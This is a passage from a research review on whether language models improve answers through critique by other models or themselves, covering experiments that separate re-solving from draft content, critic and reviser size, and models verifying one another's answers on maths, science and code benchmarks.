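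The evidence comparing the two kinds of critique on commonsense and science questions is poor. Xu and colleagues got their commonsense results from copies of one model. Wang and colleagues used different models but studied the quality of explanations. On ARC-Challenge, five of the six critics Tang and colleagues tested did worse when given a solution than when working alone. None of these studies gave the same CommonsenseQA or StrategyQA drafts to both kinds of critic, as Tanveer did with olympiad maths. Results for graduate-level science conflict, with self-critique lowering GPQA accuracy by up to 23 points in one study and Self-Refine raising it by 22 in another, though scoring problems may affect both.

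Even a well-run comparison on fixed drafts can't fully isolate the benefit of using a different model, because a different model is usually also a better or worse reviewer. In Song's test with the planted errors in code and documents, two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the author model, together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by an outside model together found 56.7 per cent. This improvement might reflect GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than a benefit of diversity, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

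Tanveer's result has the same two possible explanations. gpt-oss-20b may have raised fewer false alarms because it did not share Gemini's errors, or because it is better at olympiad maths. Separating these explanations would require reviewers of equal ability from different model families. Tanveer originally planned to study whether differences between models' errors predict the benefit of combining the models, but could not find a level of difficulty at which the three available models made mistakes at similar rates.

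## Experiments that separate the critique from the critic's own ability to solve the problem

A stronger second model may raise accuracy by solving the question again, whether it writes the new answer itself or passes its solution on in a critique. Comparing the result with the critic's solo score, as with Tang and colleagues' supplied solutions, can reveal this but doesn't show what the draft or the critique contributed. To find that out, researchers have to remove the draft and the critique one at a time.

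Early experiments gave conflicting results. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a weaker model repair its own program using feedback from a stronger model. On APPS, a set of programming exercises, both Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better with the stronger model's feedback than with their own. The stronger model could still have described the correct program in its feedback, so the improvement may have come from its ability to solve the problem. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. The content and correctness of the criticisms seemed to make little difference to the final score.

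### Four conditions and three effects

In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, published in April 2026, Ning and colleagues split the gain from a second model into parts. They ran four conditions on the same questions:

1. The author model answers alone.
2. The second model reads the author model's real draft, looks for errors and gives its own best answer.
3. The second model answers alone, with the same prompt that the author model had.
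4. The second model gets the same review prompt as in condition 2, but with an empty draft.

For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft has the same layout as a real one, with two reasons followed by an option letter. The reasons contain no information about the question, and the letter comes from a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the question. For programming problems, the empty draft is valid but empty code.

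If *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the accuracies in the four conditions, the total change is

*a*₂ − *a*₁ = (*a*₃ − *a*₁) + (*a*₄ − *a*₃) + (*a*₂ − *a*₄).

The first bracket is the re-solving effect, the gain from discarding the draft and giving the second model only the question. The second is the scaffold effect, the difference made by adding the review prompt and a placeholder draft with no content. The third is the content effect, the difference made by replacing the placeholder with a real draft. The three effects add up to the total because *a*₃ and *a*₄ cancel.

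This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that each bracket isolates one cause. The scaffold effect combines a change of prompt with the addition of an empty draft. On multiple-choice questions, the empty draft also proposes an answer, which will usually be wrong. An easily swayed reviser would do worse with it, which would make the real draft look more useful than it is.

### Science questions

Ning and colleagues used two pairs of models. In the first, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the drafts and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini revised them. In the second, the older GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and Gemini 3 Flash revised them. These are the accuracies on 198 GPQA questions, in per cent:

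| Author model → reviser | Author model alone | Reviser with real draft | Reviser alone | Reviser with empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

In the first pair, revision raised the number of right answers by 35, from 122 to 157. Re-solving accounts for 29 of these, the scaffold for −3 and the content for +9. In the second pair, the total gain is 107 questions, with 112 from re-solving, 1 from the scaffold and −6 from the content. Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 2.5 points higher in this pair if it had never seen the drafts, so the 54-point rise in accuracy across the first two columns is not evidence that it is an outstanding critic.

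The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions on which two conditions disagree, to check whether such differences could be due to chance. For the content effect in the first pair, GPT-5-mini was right only with the real draft on 16 questions and right only with the empty draft on 7. The test statistic is (|16 − 7| − 1)² / (16 + 7) = 2.78, which gives *p* = 0.095. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the effect is not significant. For re-solving, the split is 45 to 16 (*p* = 0.0003). The content effect in the second pair is not significant either (*p* = 0.18).

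The content effect in the first pair is not statistically significant, but with 23 disagreements among 198 questions, it could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about nine points. The GPQA results show that re-solving is the main source of the gain, but they can't rule out a modest benefit from reading the draft.

The question-by-question results make that benefit look doubtful, at least for the first pair. Of the 122 questions Flash-Lite got right, GPT-5-mini got 106 right with the draft and 106 without it, so seeing a correct answer didn't help overall. The draft's small advantage came entirely from the 76 questions Flash-Lite got wrong, where GPT-5-mini got 51 right with the draft and 45 without. Perhaps a wrong answer helps by ruling out an option. But GPT-5-mini got 17 questions right only with the draft and 11 only without it, and chance could easily produce that split.

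GPT-5-mini had a fix rate of 67 per cent and a break rate of 13 per cent, which would normally count as excellent criticism. But of the 51 questions whose answers it fixed, it also answered 38 correctly without a draft.

### Expert questions and code

The researchers repeated the experiment on 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and on 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The effects are in percentage points, and rounding accounts for small mismatches in the sums:

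| Questions | Reviser | Total | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini | +17.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | +54.0 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5-mini | +7.5 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Flash | +26.2 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini | +33.3 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
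| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3 Flash | +49.6 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

The pattern on Humanity's Last Exam is the same as on GPQA, though it is less clear for GPT-5-mini, where re-solving accounts for about two thirds of a small gain. Neither content effect on this benchmark is significant.

The result was different for code, where GPT-5-mini solved 61.1 per cent of the problems alone and 87.0 per cent when it had an empty piece of code to "review". The empty code contains no method for solving the problem, so the gain can't come from correcting errors. Ning and colleagues suggest that the empty code leads the model to write a complete working program, including the parts that read the input and print the output. If so, some of the gain may come from the model writing programs in a format that the tests can run. The function name in the empty code wasn't responsible, since the model did almost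 as well without it (86.4 per cent). The wording of the review prompt might be responsible, because no condition used that prompt without a draft.

Real drafts significantly hurt performance on code compared with empty ones. For GPT-5-mini, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. In one example, the weak draft read its input in a fragile way, and the reviser kept that structure when it could have written something more robust. Comparing scores before and after the review would have suggested that the review added 33 points, although GPT-5-mini would have done better with an empty draft.

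### A weak reviser and a strong draft

Swapping the two roles removes the stronger second model from the explanation. Kamoi and colleagues recommend a test of this kind in their checklist, which asks researchers to try cross-model correction on mistakes made by stronger models. On GPQA, the reversed pairs did as follows:

| Author model → reviser | Author model alone | Reviser with real draft | Reviser alone | Reviser with empty draft |
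|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini → Flash-Lite | 77.3 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 30.8 |

The content effects are now large and significant, at 14.6 and 26.8 points. A good draft helps a weak reviser, but the reviser still makes the draft worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 23 points higher when it saw Gemini 3 Flash's answer than when it worked alone, but 32 points lower than if it had copied that answer. The results on Humanity's Last Exam show a similar pattern. On LiveCodeBench, however, the weaker revisers improved the stronger models' programs by 5.1 and 7.9 points, so a reviser doesn't always have to be the better solver.

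The swap runs every model alone a second time, so it also shows roughly how much the scores vary between runs. On GPQA, each model's two solo scores differ by at most about one point.

### What the four conditions leave out

The experiment tests revision but not critique in the sense of a separate text that another model acts on. The reviser looks for errors and gives its answer in a single response, and the author model never replies. For multiple-choice questions, the drafts also give a critic little to check, since they contain only one short reason for the chosen answer and one against the most plausible alternative. A full rationale with checkable intermediate results might have a larger content effect.

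None of the conditions has a model revise its own draft, but the decomposition can be applied to that case. If the author model and the reviser are the same, conditions 1 and 3 are two attempts by one model with the same prompt, so the re-solving effect is zero on average. Any gain from self-refinement must then come from the scaffold or the content. Cross-model refinement can also gain from re-solving, which gives it an advantage over self-refinement whenever the second model is stronger and does the revising.

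Ning and colleagues also did not use grade-school mathematics or commonsense questions. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are hard tests of knowledge, on which a stronger model may have knowledge that the author model lacks. On grade-school problems such as GSM8K, good models rarely lack the necessary knowledge, so re-solving the problem could matter less, but there would also be few errors to correct.

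### Changing the size of one model at a time

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang and colleagues treated writing, critique and revision as separate steps and varied the size of the model at one step while holding the other two fixed. They used two open model families, with six sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion.

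The five tasks are scheduling meetings around travel times and people's availability (Meeting Planning), solving logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house (ZebraLogic), summarising news articles, making programs faster, and filling in a missing sentence in a story. For each role, the table shows the gap between the best and worst model sizes when the largest model fills the other two roles. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3 and the second is for Gemma 3.

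| Task | Author model | Critic | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 |
| News summaries | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
| Missing sentence | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in all ten rows of results. The reviser's size mattered most on every Qwen3 task and on two of the five Gemma 3 tasks, while the author model mattered most on the other three. The critic's size still made a difference of up to nine points in Meeting Planning, which is about as large as the benefit of having a critic at all.

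When all three models are Qwen3-32B, this is ordinary self-refinement with a separate critique step. The smaller critics are different models from the same family. Replacing self-critique with critique by one of them changed the result by at most nine points on any Qwen3 task, and usually by much less. The experiment can't show what a critic from another developer would add, because every group of three models came from one family. Two Qwen3 models may well miss the same errors. If they do, a larger Qwen3 critic would add little, and the critic's size would seem to matter less than it might with an unrelated model.

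### A very small critic against no critic

Yang and colleagues tested whether critique has any effect by comparing revision without a critique to revision guided by the weakest critic available, Qwen3-0.6B. They averaged the difference over author model sizes and then over reviser sizes.

On ZebraLogic, the small critic raised the share of correctly filled cells by 7.97 points in the first average and 7.86 in the second. The gains were 9.67 and 10.34 points in Meeting Planning, 9.03 and 11.06 for faster programs, and about five for news summaries. These gains are the strongest evidence here that a critique can be useful even if the critic can't solve the problem well. When the critic, Qwen3-0.6B, revised answers itself, it often made them worse, so its critiques are unlikely to have given correct solutions to a model fifty times its size.

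The researchers also graded by hand a sample of 50 critiques each from the 0.6B and 32B critics, on a scale of 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the critique was correct and complete, a 4 that it was correct but missed something, a 3 that it was flawed but not misleading, a 2 that it was partly misleading, and a 1 that it was wholly misleading. On ZebraLogic, 64 per cent of the small critic's critiques and 70 per cent of the large critic's scored 3 or more. The large critic's main advantage was that it noticed additional errors.

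One Meeting Planning draft gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75, and started Nancy's meeting at 10:50, although she wasn't free until 11:15. The small critic identified only the first mistake, while the large critic identified both. But a capable reviser that has to rebuild the schedule to lengthen Ronald's meeting will probably detect the conflict with Nancy's availability anyway.

The reviser's ability also affects the result, since a good reviser can ignore bad advice and a poor one can misapply good advice. With Qwen3-32B as author model and critic, the revised answers scored below the first drafts in 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser had changed parts of the answer that were already right. In the other nine, it followed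 a misleading critique that the 32B reviser ignored.

The comparison between a small critic and no critic calls for caution. Each step could produce at most 700 tokens, so a critique gave the models extra room to work through the problem in writing. The critic's prompt also contained a worked example of good feedback, which in Meeting Planning objects to meetings outside people's availability. A tiny critic that had learned only to make this kind of objection could prompt the reviser to recheck the times without having found an error, and a fixed checklist might do the same. The researchers also left out the hardest schedules and puzzles, which even their largest model struggled with.

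This may be why Tanveer found no benefit from a weak critic. Llama-3.1-8B is larger than Qwen3-0.6B, but it accepted almost every olympiad solution. In one case it praised the steps leading to an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, told their critics to provide feedback, so the reviser always had something to act on. Checking a meeting time against a timetable is also much easier than checking an olympiad argument.

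### Why a better critique may not produce a better answer

A critique can only help if the reviser uses it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that varied the models' sizes, measured this in *Precise but Uncoupled* on 4,181 olympiad problems, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one arrangement, a reviewer sent its objections to a separate solver. In the other, three copies of the model discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

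The separate reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors 86 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the discussion. But when a warning was useful, the separate solver changed its answer 34 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the discussion group. Useful warnings led to a successful repair in 5 per cent of cases with the separate reviewer and 29 per cent in the discussion. Making the solver acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy, but placing the criticism directly in the text it was working from helped somewhat. A more accurate critic didn't guarantee more repairs, though the two arrangements differ in too many ways to say exactly what caused the gap.

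In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that a larger reviser also improves writing more than a larger critic does. They tested Qwen and Llama models on writing tasks scored out of ten. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion parameters raised the revised text's score by only 0.02 to 0.15 points. Using a larger reviser with the same draft and critique raised it by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

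In one example, a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a rival for the hero, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic recommended redesigning the symbolism, the rival, the climax and the ending together. A judging model rated this critique higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser carried out only scattered pieces of it. Something similar could happen in mathematics if a critic recommends a method that the author model can't execute.

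### A no-critique comparison in mathematics

Unlike Ning and colleagues and the study of model sizes, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) used a mathematics benchmark in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, with 512 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. An author model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a program with the answer key stopped it as soon as it was right. Between attempts, the author model received no feedback, its own feedback, or feedback from another model, and it always did the revising itself.

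On average, the models solved 43.9 per cent of the problems within ten attempts without feedback, 48.6 per cent with their own feedback, and 60.5 per cent with feedback from the most helpful critic for each author model. Repeated attempts alone would therefore have produced most of the gain seen with self-feedback, while the best critics added nearly 17 points to the result without feedback. The 60.5 per cent figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best critic for each author model after seeing the results. They also used the answer key to keep right answers from being revised, as in the early studies that Huang and colleagues criticised.

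The best critics might have helped by solving the problems and passing on the solutions. The researchers told the critics not to give away the answer, and had another model check the feedback to one of the author models for leaked answers. It found them in no more than 5 per cent of the responses. This check may miss a critic that solves the problem and then mentions only the decisive step.

However, a critic's solving ability did not fully determine how helpful it was. Among pairs of critics of the same author model, the weaker solver was the more helpful critic in 29 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the task. On Omni-MATH and the two puzzle tasks, the rank correlation between a model's solving ability and its usefulness as a critic was only 0.21 to 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This fits the finding that a small critic can be useful, and it means that a high solo score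 is not enough to identify a good critic.

### Reconciling the results

Ning and colleagues found little value in the draft, while the study of model sizes found value in the critique. These findings are compatible. The content effect measures how much a draft helps a model that could answer the question without it, whereas the no-critique comparison measures how much a critique helps a model that will revise the draft anyway. A weak draft may be useless to a strong solver even though a critique of that draft helps a model trying to repair it.

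The tasks also differ in how much of a draft is worth keeping. The answer to a GPQA question is one letter, so it can't be partly correct. A schedule with five meetings may have four of them right, and repairing the fifth is easier than starting again. In the study of model sizes, a better author model led to a better final answer even when Qwen3-32B did all the revising, which suggests that the reviser was using the drafts. Mathematics falls between these cases because the answer is usually a single number, but the first six steps of an eight-step rationale may be worth keeping.

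A comparison with critiques of a different draft would show which account fits mathematics better. The author model would revise its draft with a critique of that draft and, separately, with the same critic's critique of a different wrong answer to the same question. Both critiques would carry whatever the critic knows about the problem, including any solution it has worked out, but only the first would diagnose the draft's mistake. If they helped equally, the critic would in effect be re-solving the problem and passing on the result. If the matching critique helped more, the diagnosis itself would account for some of the improvement.

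Kim and colleagues ran the closest existing test, in which they shuffled critiques between writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts in each condition, starting from an average score of 72.33 out of 100. The average rose by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a fixed list of general advice, 0.55 with a critique meant for another task, and 2.78 with the matching critique. The matching critiques came from a critic that the researchers had trained to help Qwen3-8B revise. Critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training, raised the average by 1.49 points, only about half a point more than revision with no critique.

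The gap between 0.55 and 2.78 shows that the critique's content mattered. But a critique of another task lacks both the diagnosis and any knowledge of the question, so the shuffle doesn't show which of the two made the difference. In code, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used placebo feedback with small models and found that the layout and presence of extra text could not fully explain the repairs. But the useful information there came from running the programs on tests, not from another model's opinion. In mathematics, the comparison would need problems that the author model often gets wrong and a critic that is no better at solving them. Running it with self-critique as well would show whether the critic's diagnoses are any better than the author model's own.

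## Experiments in which every model checks every other model's answers

A critic must recognise that an answer is wrong before it can help correct it. Researchers can measure this ability separately by asking a model, called a verifier, only to judge whether an answer is right or wrong. These verdicts are easy to collect and score, so a single study can test every model as both author and verifier. Each verifier then judges its own answers and other models' answers under the same prompt, a comparison that few of the revision experiments included.

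In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, check one another's answers. Sixteen are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The main results come from the other 21, which were trained further to follow instructions or to reason at length. Six of the nine benchmarks are GSM8K, 963 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, CommonsenseQA, GPQA and two parts of the MMLU collection of exam questions. The other three are puzzles that the researchers generated: Boolean satisfiability, Sudoku grids with twelve empty cells, and products of 4 × 4 matrices.

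The prompt tells the verifier that it is a teacher marking a student's answer, without naming the model that wrote it. The verifier reasons in writing and then gives its verdict. Lu and colleagues compare three settings, in which a model checks its own answers, those of other models in its family, or those of models in other families. They discard answers that don't have the required format, so that restating an answer in a readable form doesn't count as improving it. This probably also removes long solutions to hard problems that were cut off at the length limit, which would make some of the models that wrote the answers look more accurate than they are.

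### What a verdict is worth

A verdict changes nothing until some procedure acts on it. In the procedure that Lu and colleagues have in mind, the author model answers a question repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer. Let *A* be the author model's accuracy, as before. Let *t*, the true acceptance rate, be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *w*, the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The verifier's precision is the share of accepted answers that are right:

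precision = *At* / (*At* + (1 − *A*)*w*).

Verifier gain is this precision minus *A*.

If an author model is right 60 per cent of the time and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones. If it also accepts half of the 40 wrong ones, 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, which is a precision of 0.73 and a gain of 0.13 over the author's accuracy. If it accepts only a fifth of the wrong ones, 54 of the 62 accepted answers are right, and the gain is 0.27. A verifier that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones has no gain, but its verdicts can still be accurate. For example, if the author is right 90 per cent of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer gives the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time.

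For a given author model, precision depends only on the ratio of *t* to *w*. A stricter verifier that accepted 45 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones would also reach 0.87, but the author model would need about three attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.6. A false alarm here only leads to another attempt, whereas in critique and revision it can lead the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

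Lu and colleagues checked the formula by resampling answers with 144 pairings of twelve smaller models. They allowed up to ten attempts per question and kept the last one if the verifier rejected them all. Pairings with a higher calculated gain tended to gain more in practice, and the match was closer with ten attempts than with three.

The calculated gain assumes unlimited attempts, and Lu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Resampling can achieve far less. Suppose the author model in the example always solves the same 60 questions and never solves the other 40. Resampling then adds nothing, because every new attempt at those 40 is also wrong, but the formula still gives a gain of 0.27. Verifier gain is therefore more useful for ranking pairs of models than for predicting how many points a second model will add.

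### Self-checking compared with checking other families

On average, gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that solved more questions also judged answers more accurately overall. But they accepted more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written than weaker models did, and slightly fewer of those from other families. They therefore gained no more from self-checking than weaker models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families tested, gained almost nothing from it, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models still gained something.

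Part of this contrast is arithmetic, as in Tang and colleagues' comparison, because accuracy can't rise by more than the share of answers that are wrong. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones adds 27 points to the accuracy of a model that starts at 60 per cent, but less than 8 points if the model starts at 90 per cent. Many of the models that a strong model checks in other families are weaker than it is, so its gains there would be larger even if its verdicts were equally good in both cases.

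The rise in false acceptance is more informative because it has no such ceiling, but it has another possible cause. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to maths, knowledge and language questions, and found that strong models' errors are harder for almost every verifier to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong maths answers but only 17 per cent of Qwen3-32B's, although it had written neither set. As Lin and colleagues had suspected, weak models make more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones more often miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. A strong model may therefore accept many of its own wrong answers simply because they are more convincing.

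*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects. Six small open models that can read images answered medical questions from five datasets. Each model then judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgements. The statistical analysis accounted for some verifiers being more lenient than others and for some models' errors being easier to accept.

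All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. A verifier that accepted half of comparable errors by other models would accept about 70 per cent of its own at the lowest ratio and 90 per cent at the highest. This is the best evidence that self-checking has a weakness that the difficulty of the errors does not explain. The size of the effect may differ in maths. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, and the models in the main test accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers on average.

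### Why models accept their own mistakes

Like Tie and colleagues, Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models gain little from checking their own solutions because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Lu's team searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

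This can explain the missing gain only if the earlier checks had removed most of the errors the model could find. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined such checks in eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Two of these models, Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek model, are also in Lu and colleagues' grid. After a model's first candidate answer, more than 90 per cent of its further checks left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The extra checking used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

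Checks that correct so little can't have used up much of the possible gain. Kang and colleagues did not count corrections made before the first candidate answer, which may be more common, so their results don't rule out the explanation. But the results fit better with models that fail to detect their remaining errors both while solving and afterwards. Searching for the word "wait" also can't distinguish a real check from a stylistic habit.

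A competing explanation is that models are biased towards their own work. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models judge two anonymous answers, one of which was their own. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 86 per cent of the time on 500 MATH problems and 73 per cent of the time on MMLU. However, most of its preference for itself was justified. On the maths problems where only one answer was right, it was correct about 97 per cent of the time when it chose its own.

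Those figures don't show that authorship caused the wrong choices, because a judge that couldn't solve a question may be unable to recognise the right answer whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose that one too. On average, this inability accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference in four earlier experiments that the researchers reproduced. After accounting for it, only about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

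Favouritism is therefore a smaller part of the problem than the early studies implied, but Jin and colleagues still found an effect of authorship. A model could show this effect without favouring its own writing, because a verifier that solves the problem itself and reaches the same wrong answer will accept that answer. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79 per cent of the time. In a stricter analysis, only about 8 per cent of the new answers were right.

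Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers often write their own solutions and compare the results. On hard problems, when a verifier rejected a right answer, its own solution contained a mistake in 39.1 per cent of cases. Re-solving could also explain why the models in Jin and colleagues' study accepted their own right answers more readily than other models' right answers, since a model that has solved a question once can usually solve it again.

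If repeated mistakes are the main cause, a second model helps to the extent that it gets different questions wrong, or at least gives different wrong answers. Telling a model to judge its own work more impartially, or hiding that it wrote the answer, would then do little.

### Similar solutions

Lu and colleagues also examined whether a verifier is more useful when it writes differently from the model it checks. For twelve models, they converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measured how similar two models' embeddings were for the same problems. Excluding self-checking left 24 pairings within model families and 108 across them.

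The verifier accepted more of the author's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. The gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern. Lu and colleagues found broadly similar results across families with a different measure, the probability that the verifier assigns to the author's text.

The models' ability could produce these correlations. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models both write long solutions in which they backtrack, so their solutions probably resemble each other. They are also strong authors, so a verifier has few errors to remove, and Zhou and colleagues' grid suggests that those errors are hard to spot. Two models that answer most questions correctly will also tend to write similar solutions because they reach the same results. A better test would give each author several verifiers that are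 equally good at solving the questions but differ in how closely their solutions resemble the author's.

Models from different families can also be closely related. The DeepSeek models in this grid are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of R1, its large reasoning model, but Lu and colleagues count them as a separate family from Qwen. In the comparison that includes both base models and their further-trained versions, they put those in separate families too. If a shared origin makes models miss the same errors, the averages across families understate how much an unrelated verifier could help.

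### What reasoning training changes

Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen base models with versions trained further, including by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The further training raised average accuracy by 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4 per cent for Qwen3. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base models did, and gained less from checking their own answers. They gained more from checking other families' answers, and this improvement was largest for Qwen3.

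The models had fewer errors of their own to remove after training, and probably harder ones, so the lower gain from self-checking doesn't mean that training made them worse judges. The answers from other model families stay much the same, so better judgement produces a larger gain when the models check those. In practice, a strong model's verdicts are still more useful on another model's answers than on its own.

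A more controlled experiment casts some doubt on the idea that models automatically get better at checking solutions when they learn to solve problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to solve maths problems. The training did little to improve the models' ability to judge their own solutions. Their accuracy in judging a DeepSeek model's solutions rose by 0.4 points for the smallest model, fell by 4.6 for the middle one and rose by 4.4 for the largest.

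Unlike Lu and colleagues' base models, these models had already learned to follow instructions. Part of the improvement that Lu and colleagues measured across families may therefore come from models learning to carry out the verifier's task at all.

### Calculations and facts

Gains also depended on the subject, and were larger on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and satisfiability than on CommonsenseQA, GPQA and both parts of MMLU. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much easier an answer is to check than to find. Checking a finished Sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. Checking a satisfiability answer takes even less work, since the verifier only has to substitute the proposed values into the formula. But a model that doesn't know which of several scientific claims is true lacks the same knowledge when it checks another model's choice.

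Although matrix multiplication is pure calculation, it is among the less checkable tasks, along with the factual questions, because the usual way to check a product is to multiply the matrices again. The important difference is therefore whether checking takes less work than answering, and in some mathematics it doesn't. Easier tasks generally gained more from another model's verdicts, but AIME was an exception. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models had been trained on similar problems, which is plausible because the competition's past papers are public.

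On open questions, checking a fact can take less knowledge than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that they learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled the scores of basketball games from 2013 only half the time, but it accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. The gap between recognition and recall mostly closed for facts widely covered on the web, because the models could recall those too. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, as one would expect when a model lacks a fact that it cannot deduce.

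The formula above would give a gain of 0.37 for the basketball figures. But the false scores were altered versions of the true ones, and the model would presumably find its own wrong guesses harder to reject.

Lu and colleagues may have seen so little gain on facts because of the question format. CommonsenseQA, GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, so the author model only needs to recognise the right answer among the options, and the verifier's task is no easier. Verification might help more on questions that require a name or a date without listing options, where seeing a candidate answer could help even a verifier with no more knowledge than the author model.

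### Larger and newer models

None of the models in Lu and colleagues' grid has more than 72 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 are proprietary. Evidence on larger models suggests that self-checking retains some value. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses open-ended problems at the frontier of what models can solve, with human experts marking each step. It reports that three models, when checking their own solutions, judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. If they had accepted every step, the two shares would have been equal, so they must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

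*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports a fairly small difference between large and small verifiers on complete proofs. Balanced accuracy, which weights sound and flawed proofs equally, ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the smaller open models accepted noticeably more flawed proofs, the kind of mistake that matters most for verifier gain.

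Neither result compares a model's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on other models' answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) comes closer. It tested answers written by two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that agreement among several models selected answers better than the answering model's own verdicts did. However, a panel has advantages that a single outside verifier lacks. Jin and colleagues' grid includes models from 2026, but they are small and answer questions about images. The size of the own-error effect in frontier models on written maths is therefore still uncertain.

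### From a verdict to a better answer

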